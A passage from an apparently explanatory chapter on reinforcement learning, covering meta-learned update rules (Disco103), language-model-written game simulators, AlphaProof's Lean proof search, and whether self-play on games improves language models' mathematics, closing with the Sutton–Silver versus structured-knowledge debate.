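θ′ = θ − η∇L_φ(θ)

Here η is the step size. An outer process changes φ so that agents trained by the rule earn more reward. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Briefly's *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the rule was learned from the experience of a population of agents in many complex environments. The method does not specify what some predictions mean. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* reports that these predictions came to signal upcoming events such as large rewards, and how varied the agent's own choices would soon be.

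The Disco57 rule outperformed all earlier rules, including MuZero, on the Atari benchmark. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its interquartile mean as 13.86, or 1,386% on the human-normalised scale. MuZero's 2,041% is a median, so it isn't directly comparable.

Disco57 also worked on three benchmarks that played no part in its discovery: Procgen, Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. Another version, Disco103, learned from a more varied set of environments and performed better. This is transfer across very different images, game rules and rewards. The learning rule can help an agent learn more from its experience, but each agent still has to get that experience in its new game.

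Discovering a rule requires training many agents, so only a large project could do it. Using one takes far fewer resources, because Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* provides the finished Disco103 rule and code for training new agents, so a team doesn't have to budget for discovery. To test whether the rule helps on a new task, the team can compare Disco103 with a standard rule under the usual controls.

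## Using language and program code to carry knowledge between tasks

Written language and program code can carry facts about games, unlike a learning rule such as Disco103. A large language model has learned from text what boards, turns and legal moves are before it is given a new game. Researchers have used this knowledge to write simulators for tree search and to give an AlphaZero-style learner a better starting point than random weights. Others have trained language models through self-play to test whether practice at simple games improves their mathematics.

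### A simulator written by a language model

AlphaZero needs a programmer to supply a simulator of the game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave that job to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. Their agent prepares for a new game in five steps:

1. *Random play.* The agent plays five complete games at random and records the states, observations, legal moves and rewards.
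2. *Writing.* Gemini reads the written rules and the five records. It then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state, gives the rewards and recognises the end of the game.
3. *Testing.* Each recorded move becomes a set of automatic tests. Given the same state and move, the program must produce the recorded result.
4. *Repair.* If a test fails, Gemini receives the error and rewrites the program. The system keeps several versions and usually repairs one that passes many tests or has had few repairs. It stops when every test passes or after 500 calls to Gemini.
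5. *Planning.* A Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program as its simulator, with 1,000 simulations per move. It has no trained network. To evaluate a new position, it plays ten random games from there or uses a value function that Gemini wrote.

In games with hidden cards, Gemini also writes a function that guesses a history consistent with what the player has seen. The search then plans from many such guesses.

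The researchers tried ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. The table gives results for the five games in which both players see everything, from 200 matches against each opponent. One opponent was Gemini choosing moves directly, and the other used the same kind of search with the true rules.

| Game | Calls to Gemini | Accuracy on new moves | Wins against Gemini | Wins by forfeit | Wins, losses and draws against search with true rules |
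|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.0 | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 200 |
| Connect Four | 2.0 | 100% | 200 | 3 | 97, 103, 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 2.4 | 100% | 182 | 0 | 125, 75, 0 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 5.2 | 100% | 200 | 189 | 67, 60, 73 |
| Backgammon | 16.8 | 99.93% | 200 | 200 | 15, 185, 0 |

Lehrach and colleagues report that their agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, but many of the wins were forfeits. A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move or failing to answer in time, and the software did not show players which moves were legal. The backgammon and chess results therefore show mainly that Gemini could not follow the rules. The results for Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better evidence that planning helped.

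The agent lost to Gemini at Hand of War, an invented card game, by 118 games to 68. It beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because Gemini forfeited almost every game. The method itself failed at gin rummy. After 500 calls, the program still predicted only 75% of new moves correctly, probably because the scoring has so many stages, and the agent forfeited 94% of its games against search with the true rules.

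### How the code differs from MuZero's model

The code-writing agent learns from five random games, far less experience than MuZero gets, but it starts with two large advantages. It receives the rules in words, and Gemini has already learned from a vast amount of text and code. It also receives states as structured data, whereas MuZero can learn from screen images.

MuZero's learned model only has to support its own policy, value and reward predictions. But the tests for a code model check the whole recorded state, so in the room with the door and the lamp, the program would have to track the lamp. A user who later wanted the lamp on could rewrite only the reward function. The search would need no retraining, because its random playouts do not depend on the old reward.

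The agent also has no trained policy or value function, which limits how well it can play. Random playouts are a poor guide to a complicated chess position, and the researchers did not test the method on full chess or Go. They did train a policy for 10 million steps inside the generated programs, but in Connect Four it lost all 200 games to tree search in the same program. The policy had trained only against random moves, so its losses are weak evidence of what AlphaZero's self-play could achieve with such a simulator.

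The tests can also miss mistakes. Suppose a rule matters once in every 1,000 moves of random play, and the recorded games contain 200 moves. The chance that no test involves the rule is:

0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82

Gemini may still get the rule right from the written description, but the tests can't confirm it, and a good opponent might use the rule in every game. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studied this problem using rare rules and concluded that a simulator that is accurate on random play may not be good enough for planning.

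Backgammon may be another example. Lehrach and colleagues say that in every game their agent plays about as well as the search with the true rules, but their results table shows the agent losing 185 of 200 backgammon games. If the 0.07% of wrong predictions were spread evenly, only about 7% of 100-move playouts would contain one. That seems too few to explain such a heavy defeat, so the errors may come at important moments, or the cause may lie elsewhere. Before relying on a generated simulator, a team should test it on games between strong players and have a search that uses it play against one that uses the real game.

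A language model does not have to be very large to write the code. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains small models to write it. The programs they write follow a similar format, so a tree search can use them immediately if they implement the rules correctly.

### AlphaProof's search for proofs

AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, applies AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats each statement to be proved as a separate game. The state is the list of known facts and remaining goals. An action is a *tactic*, a short line of Lean text that carries out one step of a proof. Each tactic subtracts 1 point from the score, so the value of a state is minus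 the number of steps left.

Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proof. If the parts need 3 and 7 more steps, the split's value is −7, set by the longest part, rather than the sum of −10. This rewards splits into parts of similar difficulty. At a split, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because the proof fails if any part does. A chess program has to commit to a move and search again from the next position, but AlphaProof can keep extending one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations.

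Chess has a fixed list of moves, while a tactic can be almost any line of text. A network with random weights would hardly ever write a valid one, so it would find no proofs to learn from, much as MuZero found no rewards in Montezuma's Revenge. AlphaProof therefore starts from a language model with 3 billion weights. The researchers trained it in stages:

| Stage | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|
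| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of code and mathematics, read about 50 times | Not included in the totals |
| Imitation of human proofs | 300,000 pairs of states and tactics | 10 TPU-days |
| Translation of problems into Lean | 1 million problems in ordinary language, turned into 80 million Lean statements | 100,000 TPU-days |
| Reinforcement learning | AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs | 80,000 TPU-days |

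A version of Gemini made several translations of each problem. Mistakes did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean checks every proof, so AlphaProof learns only from correct ones.

The last two stages alone used about 4.3 million TPU-hours, 96 times the self-play time available for AlphaZero's original chess run, and AlphaProof's chips were much newer. Hubert and colleagues say training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

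Reinforcement learning steadily improved AlphaProof's results on competition problems kept out of training, so what it learned transferred to new problems. The learning curves begin with a network that had already been trained to imitate human proofs, so they show what reinforcement learning added but not how much the pretraining contributed.

### Extra training on one hard problem

If a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can train further on that problem. Gemini writes simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of it, then builds on the most promising ones to produce hundreds of thousands of variants. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem together, using the same reinforcement learning as before.

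The next table gives the share of problems solved in two collections, one from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs) and one from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The IMO collection leaves out geometry.

| Average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
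| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing search 360-fold solved another 10.5% of the IMO problems. Extra training that used 100 times as much computing as the longer search solved another 10.2%, and a further tenfold increase in training added only 4.4%. This method therefore suits a few valuable problems but not a planner that has to answer many ordinary requests.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem in the competition. Each solution took two to three days of extra training. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini had generated possible answers for problems that required one. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

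Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Even with the most extra training, AlphaProof solved only 20% of past IMO combinatorics problems, compared with 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra. The translation system was also weakest in combinatorics, where it correctly translated 33% of a sample of IMO problems, compared with 81% in algebra. Poorer training problems may partly explain AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics.

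### Can simple games teach mathematics?

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a more distant kind of transfer. It trains language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The model uses no tree search but writes out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward is the result of the game.

One side of a game often has an advantage, such as moving first. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average result, b, for each role in each game, and learns from the difference between the actual result R and that average:

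A = R − b

If the first player scores 0.4 on average, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their scores fell.

After 400 training steps, the researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions, six of them in mathematics. As a control, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. "Base" models have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to answer questions.

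| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the six mathematics sets alone rose from 32.4% to 42.9%. Training on only Kuhn poker brought its overall average to 43.4%, so the other two games added little.

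Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned general habits of reasoning. Another language model found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics answers from late in training. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers. Similar reasoning therefore appears in both, but these counts don't show that the models learned it from the games.

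Another possible explanation is that the base models could already do the mathematics and almost any further training would have brought it out. Earlier research had found that even meaningless rewards can improve some language models. The SPIRAL experiments are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because training against random opponents made the models worse. Training against a fixed opponent helped at first, but the improvement then levelled off. However, base models gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points while models with more training gained only 1.4 to 2, as expected if games mostly bring out existing ability.

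*Stratagem* (2026) raises the related concern that a reward for winning reinforces a fact such as "King beats Queen" as much as a useful habit such as listing the possible cases. Its program gives extra reward for reasoning that looks useful outside the game.

### Controls in the newer studies

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared games with other training material. A language model wrote 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three gave 336 variants. To catch mistakes, the researchers had a second language model program each game from the same description, and they rejected the game if the two programs ever gave different results. This check is stricter than testing one program against recorded random play.

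A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned from its written reasoning. The smaller models began their own self-play only after this distillation. The scores are averages over 13 sets of questions. The four kinds of distillation used the same teacher.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 53.5% | 43.1% | 54.3% |
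| Distillation: moves without the reasoning | 28.8% | 13.3% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Distillation: reasoning on other problems | 60.8% | 67.2% | 53.7% | 61.8% |
| Distillation: SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% | 68.4% | 42.7% | 62.7% |
| Distillation: GameSmith's games | 62.5% | 70.3% | 47.9% | 65.1% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from copying the larger model's reasoning. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this distillation added 17 points, while self-play added 2.4. In the other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Copying reasoning about ordinary problems worked about as well as copying reasoning about SPIRAL's games in three of the four models, and much better in the fourth, Mistral-Nemo.

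The case for games is stronger in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7% on mathematics after distillation from GameSmith's games and 40.6% after distillation from the other problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that many of their new games use arithmetic in the scoring, so the models had some directly relevant practice. With the amount of data fixed, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 also raised the overall average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

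In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained EfficientZero, a planner like MuZero, on four small board games. They turned its searches into text that compares the best move with an alternative and describes the likely reply. A language model then answered questions about the same positions without seeing this text. A frozen copy of the model, which could see the text, predicted each next word of the answer, and the researchers trained the first model to bring its predictions closer to the copy's.

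The control used the same procedure with moves from a simple rule-based player that did no search. The scores are averages over six sets of mathematics questions:

| Model | Before | Rule-based player | EfficientZero's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1% | 33.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48.3% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 19.3% | 19.2% |

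For Qwen3-4B-Base, 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics came without any search, so EfficientZero's knowledge explains at most a small part of that improvement. It may have helped more with new games, where this model's win rate rose from 15% to 35% with the rule-based player and to 45% with the searches. The last two rows show no clear gain, which again suggests that the benefit depends heavily on what the model could already do.

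### General methods or reusable structure

Researchers disagree about what these hybrids mean for the future of planning systems. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that search and learning eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, because they keep improving as computing gets cheaper. In 2025, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will limit AI systems unless they learn mainly from their own experience.

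Their best evidence comes from Go. DeepMind trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and the other by self-play. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network was the stronger player within a day of training. The success of the meta-learned update rule extends the argument from how a system plays to how it learns.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is a bet on this view. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners" through reinforcement learning. The deal, made in June, gives the company access to new Nvidia chips and was also reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By September, investors valued the company at $5 billion, according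 to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). The six include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the meta-learned rule. The money and staff make a large test possible, but they are not evidence that the method will work outside games and simulators.

In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus responded to the claims about AlphaZero by arguing that it did not start from nothing, because people had given it the rules, a tree search and a network suited to boards. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued in 2017 that people learn quickly because they build models out of reusable parts, such as objects, causes and other people's goals. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, while a trained Atari network has to learn again. EMPA, the program that assumed a world of objects and contacts, learned simple games far more efficiently than DDQN, which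 is strong evidence that such built-in knowledge helps.

Hector Geffner, who works on automated planning, has stressed the difference between learners and solvers. A learner such as AlphaZero needs long training for each task. A solver can start at once on any problem described in a suitable language, but someone has to write the description. Code world models combine the two approaches by having a learned system write the description and a general search algorithm solve the problem. The results of code world models on invented games are probably the best recent support for Geffner's position.

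Structured methods have also had some success without neural networks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program that searches for short rules to explain the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the best neural program from the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. In ARC Prize's November 2026 results, the best large language models scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a separate test made of interactive games. This suggests that a system can learn much of the structure it needs without anyone programming it in. But those models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so their scores aren't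 evidence that learning from experience alone is enough.

AlphaProof partly supports both positions. Practice took it well beyond the human proofs it had imitated, as Sutton and Silver would expect, but it began with human text and works in a language that people designed for exact reasoning. A clearer test would give two agents the same amount of computation and have them learn new games without written rules. One agent would have learned only from its own experience in other games, and the other would have a language model to write its simulator. If the first learned the new games from as little play as the second, the case for supplying human knowledge would be much weaker.
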